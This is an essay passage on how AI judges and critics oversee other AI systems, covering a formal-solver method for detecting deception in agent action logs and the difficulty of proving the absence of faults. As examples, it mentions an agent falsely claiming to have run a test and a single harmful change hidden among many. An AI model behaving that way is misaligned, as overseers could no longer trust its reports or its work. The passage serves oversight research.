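The main reply to these worries is that a judge doesn't have to be able to do the work to check it. People who couldn't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one follows the rules. Where this holds, the judge can be more accurate than the system it grades, and the limit on how many human labels a judge can save, which Dorner and colleagues proved, no longer applies.

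A judge holds up best when it has something definite to check against. In the planted-error experiment by Selvam and Ghosh, judges could compare each claim with a source. For code, a program can run tests. *FormalJudge* (2026) applies the same idea to detecting deception in records of AI agents' actions. A language model extracts simple facts from the record, and a formal solver, which applies logic exactly, works out what they imply together. For example, the model might find that an agent reported running a test and that the log contains no such test, and the solver would conclude that the report was false. With this help, a judge with 7 billion parameters was far more accurate than the best ordinary judge when checking agents with 72 billion. The advantage grew with the size of the agent.

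The solver can't correct a fact the model extracted wrongly, and someone has to state the requirement precisely enough for a program to apply. Similarly, code tests reveal only the faults their authors thought to test for.

It is also much easier for a judge to check a specific alleged fault than to establish that there are none. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to a company's software and one of them is harmful. A reviewer who examines 20 changes at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If a critic identifies the right one, the reviewer needs to check only that change. But if the critic finds nothing, the reviewer has learned little, especially if the critic and the agent use similar models and share blind spots.

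Some outputs are no easier to check than to produce. When a chatbot advises someone who wants to quit a job without savings, a judge can easily confirm that it mentioned the financial risk, but deciding whether the advice was sound takes much the same knowledge as giving it.
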